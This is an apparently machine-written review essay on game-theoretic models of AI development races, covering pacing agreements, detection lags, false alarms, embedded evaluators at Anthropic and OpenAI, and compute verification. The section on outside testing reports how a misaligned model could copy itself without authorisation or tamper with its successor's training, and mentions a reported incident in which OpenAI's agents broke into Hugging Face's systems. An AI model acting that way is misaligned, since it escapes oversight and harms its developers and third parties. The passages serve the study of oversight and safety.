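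If a firm moves slightly ahead of an agreed pace, its best response afterwards is to hold back while its rival catches up. This wait also works as a penalty for the breach, and resembles the penance that can survive renegotiation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Pacing has to begin early, though. Suppose two evenly matched firms are already above the threshold when they consider pausing. At a hazard of 0.9, they prefer to pause if safety will catch up within about six and a half weeks. If it will take longer, they would rather race forever, because a pause would leave them exposed to the danger while their profits stood still. This result depends on the assumption that existing models remain dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes this "state hazard" from "step hazard", the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.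 A pause removes step hazard immediately, so firms that mainly feared the next model would have more reason to pause even after crossing the threshold.

### What memory adds

The equilibria so far are Markov perfect, meaning that each firm's choices depend only on current capabilities and the safety threshold, not on how they came about. A breach still has consequences, because it leaves one firm ahead.

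Fudenberg and Koh then let firms base their choices on everything that has happened so far. Suppose the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. The threat of permanent retaliation can then sustain permanent pacing if, at every level of capability the firms will reach, pacing is worth at least as much as racing to each of them. If even one firm prefers racing at any of those levels, permanent pacing cannot be sustained. This result holds for many kinds of profit function, including ones that differ between the firms.

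Rivals can sustain any agreement that both prefer to a permanent race if each sees a breach and reacts at once. In the usual repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who breaks the agreement earns a round of extra profit before the other responds. An immediate response is equivalent to making the rounds very short, so the discount factor δ approaches 1 and the gain from a breach almost disappears. If rivals see each other's internal progress only after a delay, a breach becomes tempting again and a joint slowdown is harder to sustain.

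The threat is credible because, below the upper cutoff, a firm's best response to a rival that races is to race too. Farrell and Maskin's objection about renegotiation still applies.

For the profit function in the example, the condition for permanent retaliation to work is h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), the same lower cutoff as before. Memory therefore doesn't extend permanent pacing to lower hazards, but it can support other arrangements. If r + h is less than α and the hazard lies between the cutoffs, the firms can take turns, with one developing at full speed while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they expose themselves and everyone else to a danger that pacing would have avoided.

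When the hazard h is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough that r + h > (α² + β²)/(α − β), every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts with level firms on the threshold is a permanent race. The right-hand side is 5 in the example, so the condition fails with h = 0.3 and r = 3. Permanent pacing is still impossible in that case, but the theorem doesn't rule out some lesser restraint, such as taking turns. With r = 5, the condition holds and the theorem rules out lesser restraint too, because firms this impatient won't wait for their turn.

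Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date. The bound holds in every equilibrium if r is larger than α and safety advances at more than half the top speed. A firm can always pause, and its rival would still want to avoid a disaster, since that would end the rival's profits too. Each firm is therefore guaranteed a minimum payoff, which it could not get if the danger were too great.

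### Safety progress, patience and the speed of a takeoff

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less by pacing. At a hazard of 0.3, the example's firms race when g is 0.5. If g rose to 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and permanent racing would no longer be an equilibrium. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, which weakens the incentive to pace. But Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong as the second whenever the hazard rises linearly, or at a decreasing rate, with distance above the threshold.

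Good safety research doesn't guarantee cooperation. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to how far capability is ahead of safety. Even as g approaches 1, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of danger, because a racing firm's capability gets only slightly ahead of its safety. In the example, racing is the only equilibrium if the hazard rises by less than about 2 for each unit of capability, and it remains a possible equilibrium up to about 4.

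A firm's patience affects the cutoffs only if the danger grows during the race. The worst of the danger then comes late, and a patient firm gives it more weight. Lowering the discount rate r from 3 to 2 would halve the cutoffs of 2 and 4. Firms that doubt they will have a future to protect after a takeoff behave like impatient firms, so they are harder to deter.

A fast takeoff also makes pacing harder because the temptation to race depends on the difference between the top speed of development and the speed of safety progress. Suppose AI doubles the top speed from 1 to 2 but safety still advances at 0.5. The difference triples, from 0.5 to 1.5, and so do both cutoffs. The hazard per month would have to triple too to give firms the same reason to pace. It might, since the gap between capability and safety would grow three times as fast. But if AI speeds up safety research as much as capability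 research, safety still advances at half the top speed, and the cutoffs only double.

### Firms that disagree about the danger

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard and agree on it, which strongly favours pacing. If the firms disagree, the less worried one decides the outcome, as a single optimist can in a one-round game.

In the example, a firm that believes the hazard is 0.3 expects at least 0.435 from racing and only 0.40 from pacing, so it races. A rival that starts level with it then races too, even if the rival believes the hazard is 1.5, well above the upper cutoff. Two firms can pace if both put the hazard at 0.5, but not if one puts it at 0.3 and the other at 5.

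Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, uses a worked example in which humans have a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of AI during an 18-month takeoff at full speed. This averages to a hazard of about 0.92 a year, which falls in the example's middle regime. Someone who put the chance at 10% over the same period would estimate a hazard of 0.07 a year and prefer to race. Evidence can't easily settle the dispute, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

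Industry leaders disagreed openly about slowing down in September 2026. TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears* (2026) lists Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as calling for a coordinated slowdown, and quotes Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia as giving a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Huang has also said AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Nvidia sells chips to the labs but isn't one, so Huang's view matters less directly than that of Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta could break a slowdown by not joining.

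Zuckerberg argued that trust and alignment were becoming the capabilities that distinguish one AI model from another, and that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). In terms of the formal model, he denies that a firm can profit from capability that outruns safety. If he is right, α is small above the threshold and each firm will pace without an agreement. If he is wrong, a lab that believes him may see no need to join one.

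Even firms trying to act responsibly are also likely to disagree about what is safe, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out. A lab that thinks its safety methods are further along will advance further in good faith, and its rival may see this as a breach. If labs retaliate permanently against any breach, this honest disagreement would start a race. An agreed test of what counts as safe would help even if the labs never agreed on the probability of disaster.

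Lowering the gain from racing could lead the less worried firm to pace even if it doesn't change its mind about the hazard. A firm that believes the hazard is 0.3 would pace if racing offered less than 0.3 of extra growth. Customers or regulators could lower the gain that far by withholding the rewards for unsafe capability, though they would have to agree among themselves that it was unsafe.

### More firms, unequal harm and a possible winner

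With more than two firms, pacing can become both more attractive and harder to start. If each additional rival reduces a firm's profit at the same rate β, the extra growth from a race among n firms is (1 − g)(α − (n − 1)β). In the example, this is zero with three firms, so all three would prefer pacing at any positive hazard. But the upper cutoff stays at 1.0, so the middle regime gets wider. The fastest firm still sets the danger for everyone, so a single firm that expects the others to race can keep them all racing. Assuming two firms therefore probably makes coordination look too easy, which fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed.

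The example assumes that a disaster hurts both firms equally, but some harms fall on the firm that caused them. A firm can protect itself from those by slowing down alone. With harm of this kind, a firm in the example would slow down at a hazard above 1.0 even if the two started level, without having to trust anyone. Zuckerberg stressed that a lab whose model causes harm would face "significant" liability, Thomas reports for Reuters, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent to strengthen its security without asking others to do the same. Liability can be large, and Meta has agreed to pay up to $18 billion over claims that it designed its apps to addict children. But a company can't pay more than it has, and no court could compensate people for a permanent loss of control.

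The model's most favourable assumption for cooperation is that nobody ever wins. Profits keep growing with capability, and no lead is large enough to end the contest. Suppose instead that when both firms race, at a hazard of 0.9, one of them also wins outright at a rate of 0.2 a year. Each is equally likely to win, and the loser gets nothing more. Racing then beats pacing if the prize is worth more than about six times a firm's entire future under pacing. Firms that expect a decisive strategic advantage could easily value it more highly than that, and permanent retaliation would no longer deter them. *Against racing to AGI* contains a partial reply. The main supposed benefit of racing is stopping an adversary from gaining such an advantage, and an agreement that kept both sides from gaining one would do the same.

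### Safety progress that money can buy

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at speed g however much the firms spend on it. Gan drops this assumption. In his model, a lab divides a growing supply of computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research, and safety research builds a stock of knowledge that protects every later AI model. A slowdown then gives safety time to catch up and also frees computing power to speed it up.

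In Gan's numerical scenario, which rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments, the final model of the takeoff would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed monthly limit allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times to meet the limit. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to this research, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, counting the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff and a year of permitted delay.

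A lab can make good use of a delay because its computing power doubles every six months. If it spends the first year entirely on safety, it can then follow the full-speed path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. When safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet both the danger limit and the deadline, the plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

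Fixing g probably understates what rivals could gain by slowing down together. It also leaves out the risk that, if safety knowledge spreads to rivals, each firm will leave the research to the others. If safety research turns out to be unproductive, g is close to zero and the cutoffs in the example rise to about 1 and 2. Pacing would then mean almost stopping, and profit-seeking firms would refuse it at hazards where they would have accepted a faster safe pace.

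Gan leaves the rival's decisions out of his model and treats the moment the rival catches up as the regulator's deadline. The model permits a year of delay, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about that long to catch up if the leader halted. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, mutual pacing can begin once the rival catches up. Which model is right depends on whether the rival would also pace itself at that point.

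## Can rivals see a breach in time to answer it?

A repeated game in which nobody learns what the others did is no different from a game played once. Labs and governments do learn what their rivals have done, but late and imperfectly. The detection lag, which is the time between a breach and the rival learning of it, uses up part of the time available to respond. In the earlier example of a year-long takeoff, rivals had to respond within 1.3 months to deter a breach worth 20. If they need three weeks to decide and act, they have about two and a half weeks to detect the breach.

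### How long can a breach stay hidden?

Fudenberg and Koh work out the longest tolerable lag for the previous section's two profit-seeking firms, which can either race or keep pace with a safety threshold. Each new model now stays inside the firm for a fixed time L before it is deployed. Only then does the rival see it, and only then does it begin to earn profits and create danger. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can therefore race unseen for a time L, gaining a lead of 1 − g per unit of time. Once the rival notices, both firms race at the same top speed, so the lead of L(1 − g) never closes.

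If the hazard h is constant, a breach is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/(r − α + β + h), where a = r − α + βg + h.

The first term is what the firm earns while its rival is still pacing, and the second is what it earns after the rival starts to race. L* is the longest lag at which the firms can sustain pacing. At that lag, a breach is worth exactly as much as permanent pacing, so B(L*) = P(0).

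The next table uses the same numbers as before (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5), which make pacing worth 0.40.

| Hazard | Value of a breach noticed at once | Value of a breach never noticed | Longest lag, L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.334 | 0.402 | 1.50 |

The lags are in the model's units of time. If a unit is a year, as in the previous section, rivals have about seven months to discover a breach at a hazard of 0.9 and about one month at 0.6. The other numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters. The firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag if the hazard is below 0.5, and they can sustain it at every lag if the hazard is 1.0 or higher.

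Detection therefore has to be faster when the race is less dangerous, because if racing is only slightly worse than pacing, even a small head start makes a breach worthwhile. This is a problem for anyone designing an agreement, since governments would find intrusive inspection easiest to justify when the danger is extreme, and the firms in this model need it least then.

A faster takeoff shortens the permitted lag, L*, unless the hazard grows enough to compensate. Suppose AI doubles the top speed of development while safety still advances at 0.5. If the hazard also doubles, from 0.9 to 1.8, L* falls from about seven months to about one. If the hazard triples, L* stays close to seven months.

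Fast detection makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. In this version of the model, mutual racing is an equilibrium at every detection lag, so pacing also requires the firms to expect restraint from each other.

The model also assumes that a hidden system does nothing until its release. A lab in a takeoff would use its best unreleased systems for its own research, so its lead would grow faster than the model allows and L* would be shorter. But internal use can also be dangerous. A firm that breaks the agreement would then face the danger before it earned anything from the new system, which makes a breach less attractive. The first effect seems likely to be larger if AI greatly speeds up research.

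### When restraint is hard to see

A lab that holds back also needs its rival to notice. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study this problem with two firms that develop AI at the same speed until each chooses to stop permanently. The danger comes from developing more advanced systems, so it ends when both firms have stopped, while profits continue.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race can go only so far. At some level of technology, the extra profit from going further isn't worth the danger, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go on.

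This reasoning fails if news of a stop arrives after a random delay. While the firm that stopped waits for its rival to notice, its profits shrink because the rival's product keeps improving, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, each firm does better to keep racing as long as its rival does. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. Both firms stopping early is also an equilibrium, but with slow news they are no longer guaranteed to reach it.

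With exponential profits and a constant hazard, racing forever becomes an equilibrium when the average delay exceeds (h − α + β)/(rα). In the paper's illustration this limit is 15 units of time, although a disaster would strike after one unit on average if both firms raced. The limit is so high because the firms are very patient (r = 0.1) and value a safe future so highly that even a small chance of the rival noticing in time justifies stopping. For firms as impatient as those in the previous section, with r = 3, α = 2 and β = 1, the limit at a hazard of 2.5 is a quarter of a unit, or three months if a unit is a year.

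When news travels faster than this limit, the firms eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second keeps improving its product in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh show that under fairly mild conditions the expected overshoot of the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

### Trust and the cost of checking

Fudenberg and Koh then make each firm unsure which of two types its rival is. A rational firm will stop if its rival does, while the other type never stops. A lab whose leaders dismissed the danger altogether would behave like the second type. The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. The results below use the paper's numbers and an average delay of two units.

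- Below about 9%, both firms race forever in every equilibrium, even if both happen to be rational.
- Between about 9% and 17%, rational firms may either stop immediately or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other.
- Above about 17%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is limited, and it shrinks as trust grows. At 50% trust it is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low for the same reason the tolerable delay was long. For the impatient firms, with a hazard of 2.5 and news that takes a month on average, every equilibrium is a race to disaster unless each firm thinks the other is at least 59% likely to be rational.

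Better monitoring can undermine a plan to stop unless the improvement is large enough. Suppose each firm in the paper's illustration puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%, and both plan to stop on the same day. Each could secretly continue until it confirms that the other has stopped. If news of a stop takes more than 2.3 units of time on average to arrive, waiting for it means a long exposure to danger, so each firm does better to stop as planned. If the average is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, the wait is short enough that each firm prefers to let the other stop first, and neither stops. Only when the average is below 0.56 units is a firm better off stopping first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

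This happens only at certain levels of trust, and it assumes that a firm can't start again after stopping. But a lab that pauses training can resume within days. In the authors' pacing model, where firms can change speed at any time and see each other perfectly, a leader risked little by slowing down first. The authors point out that if firms could restart, the threat of resuming could support an earlier stop, though similar threats could also keep a race going beyond the ceiling. Labs that agreed to pause on a given date could reduce the temptation to wait by placing inspectors at both sites beforehand, so that neither had to take the other's stop on trust for long.

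### False alarms

Rivals may also misread what they observe. A sudden improvement in a lab's models could come from a secret training run or from a better algorithm. A busy data centre may be training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Labs that honestly disagree about what is safe can also each see the other's conduct as a breach, as discussed in the previous section.

Two kinds of error weaken a threat of permanent retaliation. If innocent conduct looks like a breach with probability q in each round, and both sides then race forever, the condition for restraint becomes

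δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A false alarm has the same effect as an extra chance that the game will end. If the error is instead that a rival notices an ongoing breach with probability d in each round, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + d(R − P)).

The table shows the discount factor that restraint requires in each case, with 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing.

| Payoff from a breach | Perfect information | 10% chance of a false alarm per round | 50% chance of noticing a breach per round |
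|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

False alarms are especially harmful when the prize is large. If a breach is worth 20 and false alarms occur in more than about 10.5% of rounds, no amount of patience can sustain cooperation, because the agreement is too likely to collapse by accident to be worth keeping.

Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem for cartels in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). The firms in their model can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if someone cheats but also if demand is weak. The firms start a price war whenever the price drops below an agreed level, and end it after a fixed time. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war is triggered by weak demand. The firms know this and fight anyway, because they would start to cheat if low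 prices had no consequences.

An agreement between labs might therefore have to include periods of racing even when no lab has broken it. If the racing is temporary, the labs keep much of the value of cooperation. At a discount factor of 0.9 with no errors, permanent restraint is worth 30 to each lab. With a 10% chance of a false alarm per round, the agreement is worth only 20.5 if the labs respond by racing forever, but 27.1 if they race for two rounds and then return to restraint. The threat of a two-round race still deters a breach worth 5, but not one worth 20. Where even a temporary race set off by a false alarm might cause a disaster, labs would do better to retaliate in ways that don't add to the danger, such as withholding technical help.

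Tit for tat also works badly when labs make errors. One false alarm starts the same alternating retaliation as a real breach, and it continues until another error either restores cooperation or leads both labs to race at once. Over a long game with occasional errors, two labs playing tit for tat spend equal time in all four combinations of racing and restraint. Their average payoff is 2.25 a round, compared with 3 for steady restraint. A takeoff may be too short for this average to matter, but it still leaves time for errors. If each lab has a 5% chance of misreading the other in each of twelve monthly rounds, the chance of at least one mistake is 71%.

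A more generous version of tit for tat overlooks some apparent breaches, which ends a spiral of retaliation sooner but weakens deterrence. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, very patient players can forgive up to one breach in three without making occasional cheating worthwhile. At a discount factor of 0.8 the limit falls to one in six, and when a breach yields 20, players can't forgive any.

The penance described earlier is another remedy, since a lab that breaches by accident can accept one round of punishment without retaliating. This works when the lab knows it did something wrong, but not after a false alarm, because the accused lab believes it is the victim. The two sides would then need a way to settle the facts, so a trusted inspector could be more useful for clearing innocent labs than for catching cheats.

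### What outsiders can see of a lab

Fudenberg and Koh cite METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* on the gap between the models that labs deploy publicly and those they keep internal. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and its report is a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally.

Until recently, outside testers often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a lab may use a model internally long before releasing it. During that time a misaligned model could set up unauthorised copies of itself in the company's systems or interfere with the training of its successor. Apollo thinks tests of the final version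 couldn't have prevented the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The same timing matters for an agreement between rivals. If a lab keeps a model to itself for six months and outsiders test it only in the last few weeks, the detection lag is about five months. In the example above, a lag of that length would be short enough to sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.9, but not at 0.75. Apollo adds that risk often depends as much on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, as on its models.

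### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works within a lab and sees much of what its staff see. The arrangement could shorten the detection lag in the way Fudenberg and Koh recommend, by revealing progress before deployment. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares it to placing government examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect.

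By December 2026, two leading labs had begun to set up such arrangements. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team's six members use company hardware and office space and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

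METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without approval but see less. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations. The next table lists the main assignments at both companies.

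| Lab | Evaluator | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Overall risk, incidents and company practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The section on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control, and whether anyone could detect it |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run |
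| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of internal alignment tests after initial training |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo relevant code, data and results from training, and to let it query unfinished models. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical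 difficulty, but has promised not to do so merely because the information is unflattering.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but concludes that the scheme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. This seems right on the published terms, which limit access to agreed models. A rival worried about a secret project would want an inspector who could also examine anything the lab had not agreed to show.

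Neither company designed its scheme to detect a breach of an agreement on pace. The assignments concern safety, so an evaluator could accurately report that a lab monitors its agents well without mentioning that the lab had doubled the size of its training runs. The facts a rival would most want to know are about computing power and training, which Anthropic cites as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish.

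Evaluators could still confirm compliance without publishing the figures. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. A statement that the lab has trained no model above an agreed size would fit this format. The rival would learn little beyond whether the statement was true.

A four-month pilot that reported only at its end could miss the one-month limit in the example, and disclosure periods would add to the delay. An evaluator meant to warn of breaches would need the right to notify other parties within days.

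Rivals would also have to trust the evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which some experts quoted by CNA see as a threat to independence. CNA also cites a report that both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations. METR has asked developers for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about any limits on access. Apollo Research has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. This helps rivals judge whether evaluators who reported no problems had seen enough to find them.

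Having METR at both companies may help, since it could apply the same standard to each, but the arrangement also increases the fear of leaks.

### Verifying training from outside

Governments can't rely on a rival country's labs to invite the right evaluators, but they can check for the physical resources that training requires. The most advanced models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies make, and a data centre with 100,000 of them uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity.

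States could register advanced chips when they leave the factory and track where they go. Inspectors would then compare the number at each declared site with the number sold. This comparison would reveal missing chips, but not how the rest were being used. It would also miss chips that a country smuggled or made in secret.

**Power and buildings.** Satellite images can show large data centres under construction, along with their cooling equipment and electrical substations. Construction takes long enough that a rival should get many months' warning of a new site. The rival would get much less warning if a lab switched an existing site from serving customers to training, because the switch could take days and might hardly change the site's electricity use.

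Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. Inspectors then check the snapshots against the record the developer keeps of its training run. A large unreported run would leave snapshots that the developer couldn't explain. Inspectors need to examine only a sample of chips, because a large run uses so many of them for so long.

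Random inspections can be effective without being constant. If inspectors have a 30% chance of discovering a hidden project each month, a three-month project has a 66% chance of being caught before it finishes, but a one-month project has only a 30% chance. A takeoff that shortened training would therefore make inspections less effective unless they became more frequent.

These methods suit agreements about large training runs better than agreements about AI progress in general. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so a limit on computing power that covers every dangerous project today may miss some next year. Much of the progress might also come from AI agents doing research, and from outside, their work looks like ordinary use of a model.

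### Inspections that reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a state will accept an arms agreement only if it can check that the other side is complying. But the access needed to check may also expose military weaknesses or secrets that the inspecting state could exploit. An agreement is feasible only if some level of inspection reassures one state without endangering the other. Often no such level exists, so states that would both prefer fewer weapons keep arming. In one of their cases, Iraq's government had reason to fear after the 1991 Gulf War that inspections would help the United States attack it.

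This problem is acute for AI because much of a lab's advantage is information. An inspector who learned how a lab trains its models could help a rival catch up. Inspections might also help a rival plan an attack on data centres. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by having each threaten to sabotage or destroy the other's data centres. Disclosing where the data centres are would make that threat more credible, but it would also make an unprovoked attack easier.

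The embedded evaluators have already faced a commercial version of the same conflict. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that information the labs consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes over redactions. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic, though it says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. It also requires the embedded METR team to keep its work separate from that of METR colleagues on other projects.

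One reply to Coe and Vaynman is that inspectors can ask narrower questions. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and international specialists worked on instruments that would confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the warhead's design. A similar system for AI could report whether a training run stayed below a limit while hiding the model and its data. Under Shavit's proposal, a developer can similarly commit to an encoded record of its training and reveal parts of it only to prove compliance. But both sides would have to trust the equipment, and a system able to withstand a hostile intelligence service would take time to build and test. Governments could hardly begin that work during a takeoff lasting a few months.

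Another reply is that some leakage might help, because it would have the same effect as the technology sharing that Stafford and Trager propose. A leader that expected to win would presumably reject this, but one that mainly feared a dangerous race might accept it, as long as the leaked methods didn't also reach less careful developers.

The trade-off is also less severe when a breach is easy to see from a distance. If a state could prove compliance by letting inspectors count the chips in its largest data centres, it would reveal few secrets, but it would reveal many more if it had to prove that no secret project existed anywhere in the country. At present, the size of frontier training runs makes the first kind of proof more feasible. If better algorithms allow much smaller projects to matter, inspectors will need wider access to provide the same reassurance, and fewer agreements will be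 acceptable.

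## Do people and language models reciprocate in simulated AI races?

Threats of retaliation deter a breach only if players respond to what their rivals do. People often did so in the repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed, but a breach in those games didn't leave the victim behind in a race.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a game that simulated an AI race. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. The average age was 28, and 44% were South African.

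### A race for two pounds

Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine rounds. Participants could see their rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position.

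The payoffs for each round came from Han and colleagues' earlier model. They ranged from 0.6 to 2.4 units, and two unsafe players earned more than two safe ones. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

A winner who had played Unsafe risked losing everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. The loser faced no risk and kept the round payoffs.

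The table gives the average earnings of players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

With a 10% maximum, players do best by racing no matter what their rival does, and two racers earn slightly more than two safe players. With a 60% or 90% maximum, the game is a stag hunt because each player does best by matching the other. The same formulas would produce a prisoner's dilemma with a maximum between about 13% and 51%, but the experiment didn't test that range.

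Participants could change their choice each round, however, which makes playing unsafe tempting again. Suppose the maximum is 90% and the rival always plays Safe. A single unsafe move then wins the whole prize at little risk and earns about 98 on average, instead of 59. Tit for tat removes most of this gain. If the rival responds with one unsafe move of its own, the two draw level again, and an unsafe move in the first round earns only about 53. An unsafe move in the fifth round still earns about 61, because the race may end before the rival can respond. Reciprocity therefore deters early unsafe moves in this game but doesn't quite deter late ones.

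### How strongly did people respond?

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected that participants would play safe more often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and that participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants played Unsafe 56% of the time in both conditions, even though two unsafe players earn little when the maximum is 90%.

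The rate was higher, at 64%, with a 10% maximum. But the researchers added this condition after seeing that behaviour in the first two differed from their model's predictions, and they recruited its participants later. South Africans made up 69% of this group but only 23% of the 60% group. The differences between conditions are not statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. So this is only weak evidence that participants cared how large the risk was.

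The better-known findings come from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers designed after their registered predictions had failed. The strongest predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's previous move. In one of the fullest versions of the regression, an unsafe move by the rival has a coefficient of 0.64, which multiplies the odds of an unsafe move (the probability of making one divided by the probability of not making one) by e^0.64, or about 1.9. A participant with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after a safe move by the rival would have about a 65% chance after an unsafe move.

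That figure applies to participants who were level with their rival and had just played Safe. For those who had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect is larger and would raise the same 50% to about 74%. The evidence for this difference is weak.

The result also depends on the statistical method. A different regression, which the researchers had registered in advance to study attitudes to risk, gives each pair of players its own baseline level of unsafe play. There the coefficient for the rival's move falls to 0.28, which would raise a 50% chance of unsafe play to only 57%, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Players may still reciprocate. The software matched them at random, so if both players in a pair settle into unsafe play, they have probably influenced each other. That influence may build up over several rounds instead of appearing as a quick reply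 to the last move.

The evidence about falling behind, which the paper's title refers to, is more fragile. In the version of the regression that also includes the participant's first move, being one step behind raises the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, but only after a round in which both players were safe. After a participant's own unsafe move, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. Without these interaction terms, being ahead goes with slightly more unsafe play, although that estimate isn't significant by the usual standard either. Part of the difficulty is that players get ahead by making unsafe moves, so a player in the lead has usually taken more risks already and may simply be someone who takes risks.

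First moves have a weaker association with later ones. Participants who opened with Unsafe had about 24% to 34% higher odds of playing it later, depending on the version, and the lower estimate is only marginally significant. If early moves influence later ones, and the same holds for labs, this would support making agreements early in a takeoff. But the association could equally arise because some participants preferred Unsafe throughout.

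None of these regressions explains much of what participants did from one round to the next. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading the coefficients as causal effects, because each move depends on the whole history of the race. A cleaner test would have participants play against a computer that made unsafe moves at random times.

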